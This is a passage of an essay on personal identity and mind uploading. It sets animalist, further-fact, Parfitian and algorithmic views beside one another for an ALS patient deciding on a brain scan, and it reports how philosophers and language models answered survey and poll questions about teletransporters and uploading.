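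Much depends on whether one shares Olson's reaction to the kidnappers. In Hayworth's thought experiment, John was asked before the copying and saw no reason to care which of the two Johns would feel the pin. Olson concedes that his reactions may be mistaken. The second premise seems to me much harder to deny than the first, because denying it makes her survival in the computer depend on someone destroying her brain.

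People who hold a same-brain view also have to resist the argument from gradual replacement. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of about that size, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, do the work of the neurons they replace, but this difference helps the argument only if preserving the brain's functions is enough to preserve the person, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Weir also reports Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider's point that consciousness could continue unbroken throughout the process even if the early experiences were the patient's and the later ones belonged to someone new. These replies show that gradual replacement might kill the patient, but they give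 no reason to think that any particular operation would.

### A fact beyond body and mind

On the further-fact view, survival depends on something beyond all physical and psychological facts. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, its best-known living defender, applies the case of the divided brain to himself in *The Possibility of Life after Death* (2004). Two people wake up, and both probably claim to remember his life. They can't both be him, so he is the one with the left half, the one with the right half, or neither, and we could not tell which even from a complete record of where every atom went.

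To show that the question has a real answer, Swinburne imagines a mad surgeon who tells him beforehand that one of the two people will receive ten million dollars and the other will be tortured, and lets him choose which one gets the money. He knows exactly what will happen to his brain, yet either choice seems to be a gamble. He concludes that there must be a fact about where *he* ends up that the facts about brains and minds don't determine, and that he must have an immaterial part, a soul, that determines it. Weir notes that others accept an irreducible fact of this kind without believing in souls.

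The argument depends on the choice really being a gamble. An animalist would probably say that neither of the two people is Swinburne, because neither is the original animal, and that a record of what happened to the body settles the matter. Others say that once we know everything about the brains and minds, nothing is left to find out. Swinburne replies that only a strong philosophical dogma could make someone deny that his future happiness is a factual matter. But his opponents agree that there are facts about who gets the money and what each person remembers. They deny that there is a *further* fact, and the two sides disagree about the feeling that there must be one.

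The usual objection is that nobody could ever detect such a fact, and Swinburne accepts that nobody could, even after the operation. He might survive with a changed character and few of his memories, while somebody else best matches his old character. He also holds that he and a member of his audience could have had each other's bodies while every physical and mental property in the world stayed the same. If so, two souls could presumably change places tonight without leaving any trace that their owners or their families would notice.

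That means no observation could ever count in favour of one answer over another, though it doesn't prove there are no such facts. Swinburne says that a person's soul normally goes where the brain goes, but nobody has been able to check this in even one case. His belief in a God who decides what happens to souls gives him some reason to expect this pattern, while someone without that belief can only assume it.

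### Sleep, anaesthesia and new matter

Animalism implies that we survive sleep and anaesthesia, as a credible theory should, because a sleeping or anaesthetised patient is still a living organism. It also implies that we survive the replacement of old matter with new, which is part of being alive. This gives animalists an answer to Chalmers's comparison between gradual replacement and the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains. An organism makes food part of its own living tissue, but according to Olson it can't do that with an artificial limb, so an animal fitted with one has become smaller and has a device attached to it.

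How plausible a physical view is depends on what it says has to continue. Almost nobody thinks that a person needs to keep exactly the same atoms, and a brain that replaces its atoms slowly is still the same brain. Sleep and anaesthesia are harmless if the brain only has to keep existing, but both could be fatal if consciousness must never stop. A weaker requirement, that signals between neurons never stop, allows people to survive ordinary sleep. But it implies that surgical patients whom doctors cool until their neurons stop signalling do not survive, and that the person who wakes up is someone new. That is a good reason to require only that the brain, or some slower process in it, continue.

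Swinburne's view is compatible with our surviving all of these things or none of them. A soul may stay with the body through the night, but waking up with yesterday's memories is no evidence that it did if a newly arrived soul would have the same memories. The further-fact view therefore doesn't help explain why we are so confident about ordinary survival.

### What an AI system with these views would do

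If an AI system cared for the patient and was certain that she was an animal or a brain, it would set q to 0 in the earlier arithmetic. No improvement in the scanner could then make the scan worth six months of her life, and the system would advise her against using a teletransporter, however good its safety record. It could still help her arrange a scan for after her death if she wanted her daughter to have someone to talk to who remembered their life together, but it would have to tell her plainly that this would be a new person. It would also have reason to care for the new person, who might wake up believing she was the patient and have to learn otherwise.

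A system that held the further-fact view could not confidently set q to 0 or any other number. In the survey, 33% of those who favoured this view thought the traveller survives the teletransporter, and 47% thought he dies. Some writers hope that a superintelligent AI will work out which procedures people survive. Weir replies that more computing power would not help, because on this view the physical and psychological facts don't settle who is who, and the AI would have no other data to use. He recommends keeping any change to a person as small as possible. For the patient, that means ordinary care now. But a scan made after she had died naturally would not shorten her life. A system with this view could see the scan as giving her a small chance of survival, though an animalist system would see none.

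An animalist system would accept gradual replacement of her brain at first, treating an implant like an artificial hip, but would become concerned when the devices began to do most of her thinking. If Olson is right about artificial parts, her body might live on afterward, but a machine attached to her would do the thinking. A system that took her to be her biological brain would expect her to have ceased to exist by the time the last of that brain was replaced. Under the further-fact view, nobody could say whether she would survive, so the system would favor replacing as little as possible.

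The views differ most over the preserved brain, and even animalists disagree about it. Some, including Olson, hold that an animal exists only while it is alive. A system that agreed with them would conclude that the patient ceased to exist when she died, so nothing in the storage tank is her. It might still honour her wishes about the tissue, as people honour a will. Other animalists hold that an organism exists as long as its parts stay organised in a way that makes them fit for life, even if it is no longer alive. On that view, a whole body in cold storage might still be her, but a brain by itself has lost most of the organism's structure. A system that accepted this view would advise her to have her whole body preserved.

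If she is her brain, she is in the tank, and the system would protect the tissue as it would a patient in a coma. It would refuse a destructive scan on her behalf and wait until her brain could be repaired. Chalmers finds it natural to compare a reactivated brain to a person waking from a long coma, and he notes that someone who rejects uploading could say that only the reactivated brain is the original, no matter how many uploads came first. The system would also choose a preservation method differently from a system that held the psychological view. Chemical fixation might keep her memories readable but make the tissue impossible to revive, in which case it would be the wrong method. If her survival required uninterrupted brain activity, no preservation method could save her.

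Swinburne doubts that anyone could be sure whether a revived person was the original one. He writes that if doctors thawed his body after a hundred years, the person who came to life in it might not be him. A system that shared his view could not promise the patient that she would wake up, or tell her family that she was gone. Since he thinks the soul normally goes with the brain, the system's best course would be to keep the brain whole and wait for a way to repair it.

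## The views that identity is not what matters or has no answer

The theories so far are all about whether the emulation would be the ALS patient. Derek Parfit, who made the teletransporter famous, thought this was the wrong thing for her to worry about. He argued that she could have everything worth wanting in survival without surviving, and that in some cases the question of whether she survives has no answer. Other philosophers think it has an answer that depends partly on how a community treats its members.

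### How could a double success be a failure?

Parfit first published his main argument in *Personal Identity* (1971). The argument uses the case of the divided brain, and assumes that each half could support the patient's memories and character by itself.

1. She would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into a new body.
2. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so she would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
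3. If surgeons moved both halves into different bodies, she would be related to each of the two women who woke up just as she would be to a single survivor.
4. Her relation to a single survivor contains everything that matters in survival, so her relation to each of the two women does too.
5. She can't be both women, because they are two people, and nothing could make her one of them rather than the other.
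6. Therefore identity is not what matters in survival.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Parfit compares someone who accepts the single transplant but regards the double one as death to a man who thinks a drug that would double his remaining years would kill him. The patient's extra years would run side by side instead of one after another, but she would still have them. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point, that more "you-ish stuff" can't turn survival into non-survival.

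In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit also imagines a community where every child has a twin and being an only child causes psychological damage. Parents there think it vital that each child has a twin. When triplets start to be born, they have no twin, strictly speaking, but they lose nothing, because what mattered was having at least one sibling. Similarly, he thinks what should matter to the patient is that at least one future person is related to her in the right way. If there is exactly one, we can call that person her.

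Some philosophers try to keep identity by suggesting that the patient survives the operation as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit takes this seriously. He imagines disconnecting his own hemispheres during a maths exam, working on two calculations at once, and then reuniting his mind to write up the better one. Only one person sits that exam, but the two women who result from the operation could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so he thinks we have to count them as two people.

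David Lewis also tried to keep identity as what matters, by proposing that two people were there all along. Parfit replied that sharing a stage of life with someone is a very close relation, but it is not the same as being that person. Before the operation, the thoughts of the woman in the bed are related to both later lives in the way that matters, yet each of Lewis's two people has only one of those lives.

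Animalists can reject the first step, since they think the patient would stay behind if her brain were moved. Parfit says that people who disagree with him on this point are not making a mistake, and that he would need a different case to persuade them.

### From the divided brain to the scan

Each of the two women has half of the original brain, but an emulation has none of it. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, accepts that the division argument therefore can't show that a person's mind may continue by any means whatever. Someone could agree with every step of the argument and still think that what matters is keeping enough of one's own brain.

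To get from division to duplication, Parfit needs another argument, which Mark Johnston named the Argument from Below:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts, about bodies, brains and mental states.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. Therefore identity cannot matter, though some of the facts it consists in may.

Suppose that all of Parfit's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and that surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting the new cells, or they could remove the whole brain before inserting any new cells. If a person needs the same brain to survive, Parfit lives in the first case and dies in the second. But the cases differ only in the order of removing and inserting, which nobody would think important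 in itself. Parfit concludes that if this is all his ceasing to exist amounts to, it doesn't matter. Wiley and Koene argued that a person survives either both gradual and sudden replacement or neither. Parfit can accept that he survives only gradual replacement and still deny that this difference is important.

Johnston replies that the order might matter *because* it makes the difference between surviving and not surviving. He adds that if physicalism is true, all facts consist in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves, so Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he has a closer relation in mind. Anyone who knew how a person's body and mind continued, and who understood the word "person", could work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out all the important facts about a person from the movements of particles.

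That deals with the threat of nihilism, but Johnston's first point is still somewhat persuasive. People care about a friendship without caring separately about each of the conversations and favours it consists in, and the patient might care about her survival in the same way. Swinburne would reject the argument's first premise, since he believes identity involves a soul.

### Survival by degree

Parfit replaces identity with *Relation R*, which combines psychological connectedness and continuity. He thinks connectedness is more important than continuity. Connectedness depends on direct links between mental states and comes in degrees.

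Suppose we could count the patient's links to her present self, all the links were equally important, and she lost 5% of the remaining ones in each year of ordinary life. She would keep 95% after one year, 70% after seven, 49% after fourteen and 13% after forty, while the chain of continuity stayed unbroken. If a scan lost 30% of the links at once, the woman who woke up in the computer would be as closely connected to today's patient as the patient herself would be after seven years of ordinary life.

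The comparison is rough because it treats damage and growth alike. Seven years of living would replace many lost links with new memories and plans, while a bad scan might leave only gaps.

Parfit also imagines two people fusing into one person, who remembers both their lives. If one hated red hair and always voted Labour, and the other loved red hair and always voted Conservative, the new person would be indifferent to red hair and would be a floating voter. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly death. He says that many people welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and that only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death.

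### Questions without an answer

Parfit describes a range of operations to show that identity can be indeterminate. In the first, surgeons replace none of his cells. In later ones they replace more and more, with cells less and less like his own, until in the last they destroy his whole body and build a replica of Greta Garbo. He survives the first operation and clearly isn't the Garbo replica. If there is always a definite answer to whether he survives the operations in between, then somewhere in the range a few extra cells must decide whether he lives or dies. Parfit finds that unbelievable unless people have souls or something similar.

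He concludes that in some of the middle cases it is neither true nor false that he survives. The question is then "empty", because its two answers describe the same outcome. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, you learn nothing more about the hill when someone tells you that they form a copse. If the patient's question about the scan is also empty, q in the earlier arithmetic has no value, because there is no unknown fact whose probability it could be.

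Anthony Brueckner objected that this replaces one sharp line with two, one where definite survival ends and another where definite non-survival begins. Parfit admitted he didn't know how to solve this problem, but was sure it couldn't show that there are no borderline cases.

Johnston argued that if it is indeterminate whether the patient is either of the two women, the division case doesn't show that she can have what matters when identity is definitely absent. Parfit found this implausible. If it would matter greatly that she was definitely dead, he asked, why wouldn't it matter that she was not definitely alive?

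He didn't think that every hard question about minds is empty. If an unfamiliar creature wriggles after an injury, it is either in pain or not, and he found it incredible that the question could be merely verbal. Likewise, whether an emulation is conscious should be a question of fact, even if there is no fact about whether it is the patient.

### Whether practice can decide

Courts and insurers might need an answer anyway. Parfit suggests that we could decide to say that he continues to exist as long as surgeons replace less than half his body, much as we could decide to call an audio system the same if its new parts cost less than half the original price. He calls such answers "mere decisions". Some Buddhist texts he quotes go further and say that there are no persons and that an individual is "only a conventional name given to a set of elements". Parfit thinks we should admit that persons,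 like nations, exist, but not separately from what they consist in.

Practice-dependent views give conventions more authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers long assumed that identity grounds our patterns of concern. On a practice-dependent view, those patterns partly ground identity, so whether the patient survives depends in part on whom her daughter would treat as her mother, who would keep her house, and whose future she herself plans for. If one country's citizens had commuted by teletransporter for generations, and another country held a funeral for everyone who used one, a supporter of this view could say that each country is right about its own travellers.

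This would explain why the question about uploading seems so open, since no community has yet had to settle it. But it seems odd that a change in other people's habits could save a traveller's life without any change in the machine, the traveller or the duplicate. It also leaves the patient without an answer, because her community has no settled practice about emulations.

### Wanting to be there

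The most natural objection to Parfit is that people want to be there themselves. The patient wants to see her daughter grow up, and it isn't enough for her that someone with her memories will. Parfit accepts that people have this kind of concern. He says he might care more about his child's pain than his own but could not fearfully anticipate it, and that he would not look forward to his replica's life. But he suspects that such anticipation rests on an illusion. When he redescribes his death as the fact that no later experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones, he finds that "my death seems to disappear".

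A critic can take this as evidence that the redescription leaves out what is bad about death. Both sides agree that the feeling is strong and widespread. Parfit explains it as a confusion between facts about concepts and facts about reality, while his critics treat it as a constraint on theories of survival. Some philosophers accept much of what he says about division but still see a drawback in it. Peter Unger, for instance, would regret the "loss of focus" in a life that splits in two.

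*Fission, sameness, and survival* raises a more technical objection. It argues that, on Parfit's own definitions, Relation R also holds between the two people after a division, so each would survive as the other, which nobody believes. Parfit answered a similar point from Brueckner by saying that chains of continuity must run in one direction in time, so a chain can't go back from one woman to the patient and then forward to the other.

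Care by degree also threatens moral rules that treat a person as the same throughout her life. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) suggests that a convict with few psychological links to the man who committed the crime decades ago may deserve less punishment, as an accomplice with a small part in a crime does. Promises may weaken in the same way. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. In middle age he has lost his ideals and asks for her consent. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. Advance directives, in which people give instructions for their later medical care, raise a similar problem.

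Taken to an extreme, this would let people escape their debts by changing enough. But Parfit says only that his view makes such claims more plausible, not that it entails them. He also points out that the case for deterring crime and detaining dangerous people doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves punishment. In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) accepts Parfit's conclusion about concern for one's own future but denies that moral theory has to change as a result. That seems reasonable, since people need to be able to rely on one another's promises however much they change.

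### A theory of what to expect next

Parfit thinks asking "Can I expect to wake up?" is just another way of asking whether the person who wakes up will be me. The physicist Markus Müller treats it as a separate question with an objective answer. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) begins with a dying patient who has paid a company for a destructive scan and asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor laughs and calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world. Müller thinks the patient deserves guidance that ordinary physics can't give. An experiment wouldn't help, since the simulated person would report having woken up in any case.

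His theory describes a person at a given moment as a *self state*, a pattern that includes her experiences and unconscious memories but not her location in any world. A universal rule of induction then determines which state is likely to come next by extending the regularities in the present one. In the simplest version, called the bit model, a self state is a string x of zeros and ones, and the next state adds a digit b with probability

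M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

Here M(x) is the chance that a universal computer running a random program produces output that begins with x. Short programs are more likely than long ones, so simple continuations are more likely too. After a long run of ones, for example, the next digit is very probably also a one. The number of copies of a pattern makes no difference, and Müller concludes that switching off a simulation does not generally end the lives of those inside it.

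Even if this were correct, it wouldn't settle whether the person in the simulation was the patient. The theory's basic elements are momentary states, not lasting persons. Sienicki (2024, revised August 2026) points out in *Algorithmic Idealism I* that having the same information does not imply numerical identity, and that the theory does not say whose welfare counts. Parfit could therefore ask why the patient should expect the predicted experience if the theory doesn't say that the person who has it is her.

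The theory is also far from established. The bit model assumes that nobody ever forgets anything, and Müller is still working on a version without that assumption. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller argue opposite sides of whether the theory is coherent and let the reader decide.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses similar mathematics to calculate how much one state of mind should value the welfare of another. The weight roughly halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that turns the first state into the second. Care therefore comes in degrees, but it falls very steeply. Ten extra bits would cut the weight about a thousandfold, and even a day's new memories would presumably take far more than ten bits to describe.

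### What an AI system would do if there were nothing further to find out

Suppose an AI system cared for the patient and agreed with Parfit. If she typed "Will it be me?", it would first check whether she was missing ordinary facts, because people who ask whether they are about to die usually don't know what will happen to their bodies and brains. It would tell her that the scan would destroy her brain, how much of her memory and character the emulation would probably keep, and how uncertain it was that the emulation would be conscious. Then, instead of giving a probability that the emulation would be her, it would explain that it thought the only remaining question was what to call the result, and that many philosophers disagree with this view.

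The system would need more tact than Müller's doctor. Parfit expected that people who accepted his arguments would often still feel that they were false, so the patient might agree and still be afraid. The system could ask what she hoped for. If she wanted someone to finish her work or comfort her daughter, a conscious emulation might do that, whatever anyone called it. If she wanted to be there herself, the system would have to say that it thought this wish rested on a mistake, and that she might reasonably disagree.

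In the earlier arithmetic, the system could replace q with a degree of connectedness. With the same invented figures, forty years of life in the computer would count as about 17 if each year counted 5% less than the one before. Losing 30% of her links in the scan would reduce that to about 12. The scan would then be better than six months of ordinary care if its chance of success was above about one in 24. For a system that held the psychological view and counted every year in full, the threshold would be one in 80. Parfit gives no such formula, and the system might reasonably refuse to discount her later years, since she would need care just as much at ninety as at fifty.

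The system would recommend a reliable teletransporter and would not regard a second duplicate as a disaster. But it would have no clear reason to arrange one, because philosophers dispute whether two successors are better for a person than one (see *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*). It would choose between gradual and sudden replacement on medical grounds alone. If a patient's brain had been preserved, it would ask how much of her memory and character could still be restored, and would not need to decide whether she was still in the tank. But if it accepted the division argument and not the Argument from Below, it might still think her own brain mattered and refuse to let anyone destroy it for a scan.

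A system with a practice-dependent view would look to the settled concerns of the patient and her family, and to the law. If these left the question open, it would have reason to be careful about answering it. If it told millions of people that they would wake up after a scan, it could help create the practice that made its answer true.

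## What current models say about teletransporters, uploading and identity

Several people have asked language models about survival, mostly with questions from a survey of professional philosophers. In the largest comparison, the models' answers were evenly split on whether a traveller survives the teletransporter or dies. In smaller public polls, nearly all the models answered that the machine kills the traveller, though at least one gave the opposite answer when the question was reworded.

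### The philosophers' answers

The human figures come from a month-long survey in autumn 2020, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone received 40 main questions, including one on the teletransporter and one on theories of personal identity. Uploading was one of 60 additional questions, each of which went to a random sixth of the respondents and to anyone who volunteered to answer more. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, combine several answers or write in their own.

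On the teletransporter, 35.2% of respondents accepted or leaned towards survival and 40.1% towards death. The remaining 24.8% chose "other", as someone who agreed with Parfit that the question is empty probably would have. On uploading, which the survey described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 27.5% chose survival, 54.2% death and 18.4% something else.

The philosophers were therefore more pessimistic about uploading than about the teletransporter. Doubts about consciousness probably explain part of the difference, since only 39.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. But the survey didn't collect their reasons, so its results can't separate those doubts from doubts about identity.

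In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 43.7% favoured the psychological view of identity, 19.1% the biological view and 14.9% the further-fact view, with some choosing more than one. The psychological view's rise from 34% in 2009 doesn't show that philosophers have moved towards it, because the two surveys differ. The 2009 percentages included people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject, while the 2020 percentages leave them out. The 2020 survey also covered a much broader group.

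### Thirty-seven models in the teletransporter

Qualia Garden, a website that compares language models' answers with people's, asked 37 models about the teletransporter, usually five times each. On its results page, as saved in April 2026, 46% of the answers were survival, 46% were death and 8% were other. For comparison, the site gives human figures of 35%, 40% and 25%, which match the 2020 survey. It lists 1,787 human respondents, which is close to the number who completed the survey, but only about 1,575 of them answered this question.

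Qualia Garden also asked 38 models about theories of identity, and they chose the psychological view 58% of the time, compared with 42% for humans. The 42% is scaled down from the percentages in Bourget and Chalmers's paper, which add up to more than 100 because people could choose several views.

Taken at face value, the models are more likely than philosophers to say that a person survives the teletransporter, and less likely to avoid choosing a side. The comparison calls for caution, because very small models count as much as the leading ones and one of the recorded answers is garbled text. Asking a model five times measures how consistent its answers are but doesn't add respondents. The 37 models also aren't a random sample, and models from one developer are likely to share much of their training. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 46% would be about 16 points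 either way, a range that includes the philosophers' 35%.

A more serious problem for the ALS patient is that many of the answers begin "As an AI" and describe the model. A model may answer differently about its own survival than about hers. Finding out what models would tell her would require removing those answers or asking again about a human traveller.

### Accepting the theory but not the journey

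More of the models' answers favoured the psychological view (58%) than favoured survival (46%). This looks odd, because the psychological view seems to imply that the traveller survives.

Philosophers show the same gap, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone can hold the psychological view and still think that a teletransporter is the wrong kind of cause for psychological continuity.

The models' figures are compatible with the pattern among philosophers in 2009. If models chose survival 67% of the time when they favoured the psychological view, as philosophers with that view did, those answers would account for about 39 of the 46 percentage points for survival. To supply the other 7 points, the remaining 42% of answers would have to favour survival about one time in six, which is between the rates for philosophers with biological and further-fact views in the same survey. We can't tell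 from the totals whether individual models combined their answers this way, but the totals don't show that the models are inconsistent either.

They do show that a model's theory poorly predicts what it would tell the patient. For example, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, asked five models, "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?", and listed one answer from each model to every question. All five chose the psychological view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1 then chose survival, and each gave psychological continuity as the reason.

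GPT-4o chose death, giving as its reason that the new body is a replica. Yet it had just described identity as continuity of consciousness and psychological attributes, "not necessarily" tied to "a single, unchanging body". The two answers would be consistent if consciousness must never stop, or if only the original brain can carry it forward, but GPT-4o's short answers include neither claim. A patient who knew only its description of identity would probably have guessed wrongly which answer it chose.

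### What the question is called

The AI Roundtable on Opper's website publishes polls in which a few models vote on a question and give their reasons. In most of the polls about survival, the models could also read one another's arguments and change their votes.

In Opper's *Can mind uploading be achieved?*, all six models voted yes. In Opper's *Do you believe that we will eventually find a way to “save” consciousness*, which asks about continuity after death, all six models polled voted no. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took part in both polls. Their votes are consistent, because engineers might be able to build an emulation of someone who would still be dead.

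A patient could easily miss that distinction. GPT-5.4's answer to the first question mentioned the dispute over whether an upload would be "you" or merely a copy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only that the simulation would produce "the identical mind", which could mean her own mind or one exactly like it. Someone hoping to see her daughter grow up might well take it to mean her own. On the other question, Gemini answered that the original consciousness would die with the body.

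The result was less clear when the question used the word "transfer". Opper's *Will we be able to transfer consciousness into another medium* set a limit of 40 years and let models answer "maybe". Two models voted no and two voted maybe. The two that voted no, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished transferring a mind from copying it. Claude Opus 4.6 had voted yes on whether uploading can be achieved. The time limit may also have reduced the yes votes, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the word "transfer".

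Opper's headlines and summaries also don't always match the models' answers. The site labels this two-against-two result "Majority — Maybe". According to its summary of the first poll, every model concluded that uploading is a matter of "when" rather than "if", but several had said only that it is possible in principle, and GPT-5.4 had called it unproven.

Opper's *If a perfect simulation of a person — identical memories, personality, and consciousness* comes closest to asking about identity alone. It stipulates that the simulation is conscious and is created at the moment of your death. All four models answered that you would not survive, so their answers here can't have depended on doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro argued that two such simulations could not both be you, and Claude Opus 4 argued that a simulation started before your death would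 clearly be someone else.

### One argument and several changed votes

Some version of that argument appears in nearly all the polls about survival. In Opper's *Does the teleporter kill you or are you the same person afterwards*, four of the six models initially voted that the teleporter kills you, while Sonar Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast voted that you would be the same person. Claude Opus 4.6 then raised the case of a machine that makes the duplicate without destroying the original. Sonar Pro changed its vote, and the final count was five to one that the teleporter kills you.

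Claude Opus 4.6 made the argument that Chalmers bases on a scan that leaves the brain intact. It wrote that this duplication argument "remains unanswered", but philosophers have replies to it. Grok 4.1 Fast gave one of them, that a person can branch into two survivors. None of the final answers mentioned Lewis's proposal that two people were there all along. GPT-5.4 argued that because the process could produce two equally good successors, identity can't consist simply in preserved memory and personality. As with the divided brain, this argument doesn't show that a traveller with only one successor dies.

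The poll also offered only "killed" and "same person" as answers, which excluded Parfit's view that something other than identity may be what matters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both mentioned this view but set it aside because it wasn't an option. They might have given the patient a different kind of answer if she had asked whether she should mind going through the machine.

Another vote changed in Opper's *If I clone and upload my consciousness to a computer*, which asks whether you are still alive once your body dies. Claude Opus 4.6 first voted yes, arguing that the pattern of a mind is what counts. After the other three models raised the duplicate case, it pointed out that the word "clone" implies copying and changed its vote, which made the result a unanimous no.

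Both models that changed their votes moved towards the majority. They may have found the duplication argument convincing, or they may have been responding to pressure from the other answers. That argument supported the majority in both polls, so we can't tell from the results which of these happened. We can't tell from the models' written reasons either, since a model that gave in to pressure could still produce a good philosophical argument for changing its vote. One way to test this would be to show a model the same argument from a single opponent, or a majority that gave bad reasons.

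Grok 4.1 Fast is a clearer case of instability. In the teleporter poll it was the only model to choose survival, writing, "If gradual replacement = survival, instant = survival." Opper's *Does teleportation via destruction and recreation* asks whether such a machine causes "soul death" even if it reuses the same material. Grok 4.1 Fast answered yes, now arguing that gradual replacement preserves continuity and instant destruction doesn't, and called the process suicide plus cloning. It also voted in the clone poll that the person would be dead. Reusing the original material should make survival easier to accept, so Opper's question gave it no obvious new reason to choose death. The change may have come from the phrase "soul death", the other models in the discussion, or chance.

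Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only dissenter in that poll, arguing that our bodies constantly break down and rebuild their own matter without anyone dying. The three other models objected to the gap between destruction and rebuilding. An objection only to new matter should not have applied, because the scenario stipulates that the machine reuses the old matter.

### An unbroken stream

Most of the models that answered "death" based their answer on something like an unbroken stream of consciousness or an unbroken physical process in the brain, and several accepted gradual replacement. In the poll about transferring consciousness, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested that replacing neurons one by one might move a mind, whereas scanning it would not. GPT-5.4, in the clone poll, distinguished replacing parts within one ongoing system from creating a second instance. These answers seem consistent with the first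 premise of Chalmers's argument for instant uploading but not with the second. Wiley and Koene would ask how fast the replacement would have to be for the patient to die.

GPT-5.4's answers relied on the two kinds of continuity in different polls. Its answer in the teleporter poll was that people survive anaesthesia because the same organism and brain continue. Its answer in the poll about saving consciousness required "uninterrupted subjective continuity", which an anaesthetised patient would presumably lack. A patient could therefore get either standard from the same model, depending on whether she asked about teleporters or about death. The choice of standard would matter even more to people who are preserved or unconscious.

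Another poll is hard to reconcile with these answers. In Opper's *Is it rational to never mind upload as to avoid the risk*, five of six models voted that fear of infinite suffering is not a good enough reason to refuse uploading for ever. Sonar Pro summarised the case for that vote as a mixture of Pascal's mugging (the worry that tiny chances of enormous outcomes can distort a decision), missed opportunities, the risks of biological life and engineering safeguards. If an upload is a different person, a much simpler reply to someone who fears for herself is that she won't be there to suffer. Sonar Pro didn't list this reply, although it had ended the teleporter poll by voting that the traveller dies. Counting missed opportunities also seems to assume that the person who uploads would be there to enjoy them.

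### Older and newer models

The table compares the January 2025 answers in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* with the final votes in the two later polls about teleporters. The answers and the polls include models from the same five developers.

| Developer | January 2025 comparison | Later models in the teleporter polls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: survival | Claude Opus 4.6: killed; Claude Haiku 4.5: no "soul death" |
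| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: survival | DeepSeek V3.2: "soul death" |
| Google | Gemini 1.5: survival | Gemini 3.1 Pro: killed; Gemini 2.5 Flash: "soul death" |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: death | GPT-5.4: killed |
| xAI | Grok-2: survival | Grok 4.1 Fast: same person in one poll, "soul death" in the other |

The 2025 prompt and the polls asked questions too different to show whether models have turned against the teletransporter. The 2025 prompt asked for opinions on a long list that included theories of identity. A model that had just chosen the psychological view may have tried to make its teletransporter answer consistent with it, as the reasons given by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 suggest. The polls asked whether a machine kills you or causes "soul death", and they let models argue with one another before the final vote. A fair test would ask old and new models the same neutral question, each on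 its own and many times, and then repeat it in different words.

The different designs might also explain why Qualia Garden found an even split when most of the polls were lopsided. Its 37 models included many small ones, while the polls mostly used leading models. The newest models in the polls, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, both voted that nobody will find a way to save consciousness after death. Developers have since released more capable models, and the older results are weak evidence of how those would answer.

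### Models that agree with each other

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, looked at models' philosophical opinions more broadly by giving the 2020 survey to a variety of them. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other where philosophers differ. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks. The models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism more than the philosophers did.

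Freeborn is cautious about calling these answers beliefs, because models often play a role suggested by the prompt and may shift under pressure in conversation, as the models that changed their votes on the AI Roundtable perhaps did. He still thinks the surveys show something about the positions models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them, which is also the kind the ALS patient would be having.

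Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, asked whether models told to imitate philosophers can reproduce the disagreement among them. They collected the public profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers. For each one, they told a model it was a professional philosopher with that person's university, education, specialisms and interests, and asked it to choose from the survey's answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned. Because the models were playing roles, the results are evidence of how they represent philosophers' opinions, not of which opinions they would express as their own.

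Shi and Haupt converted every answer to a number between 0 for "reject" and 1 for "accept". Within a question, the real philosophers' answers were on average 1.4 to 2.4 times as varied as the imitations' (a variance of 0.062, against 0.026 to 0.043). On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every imitated philosopher the same answer. Shi and Haupt call the result an artificial consensus.

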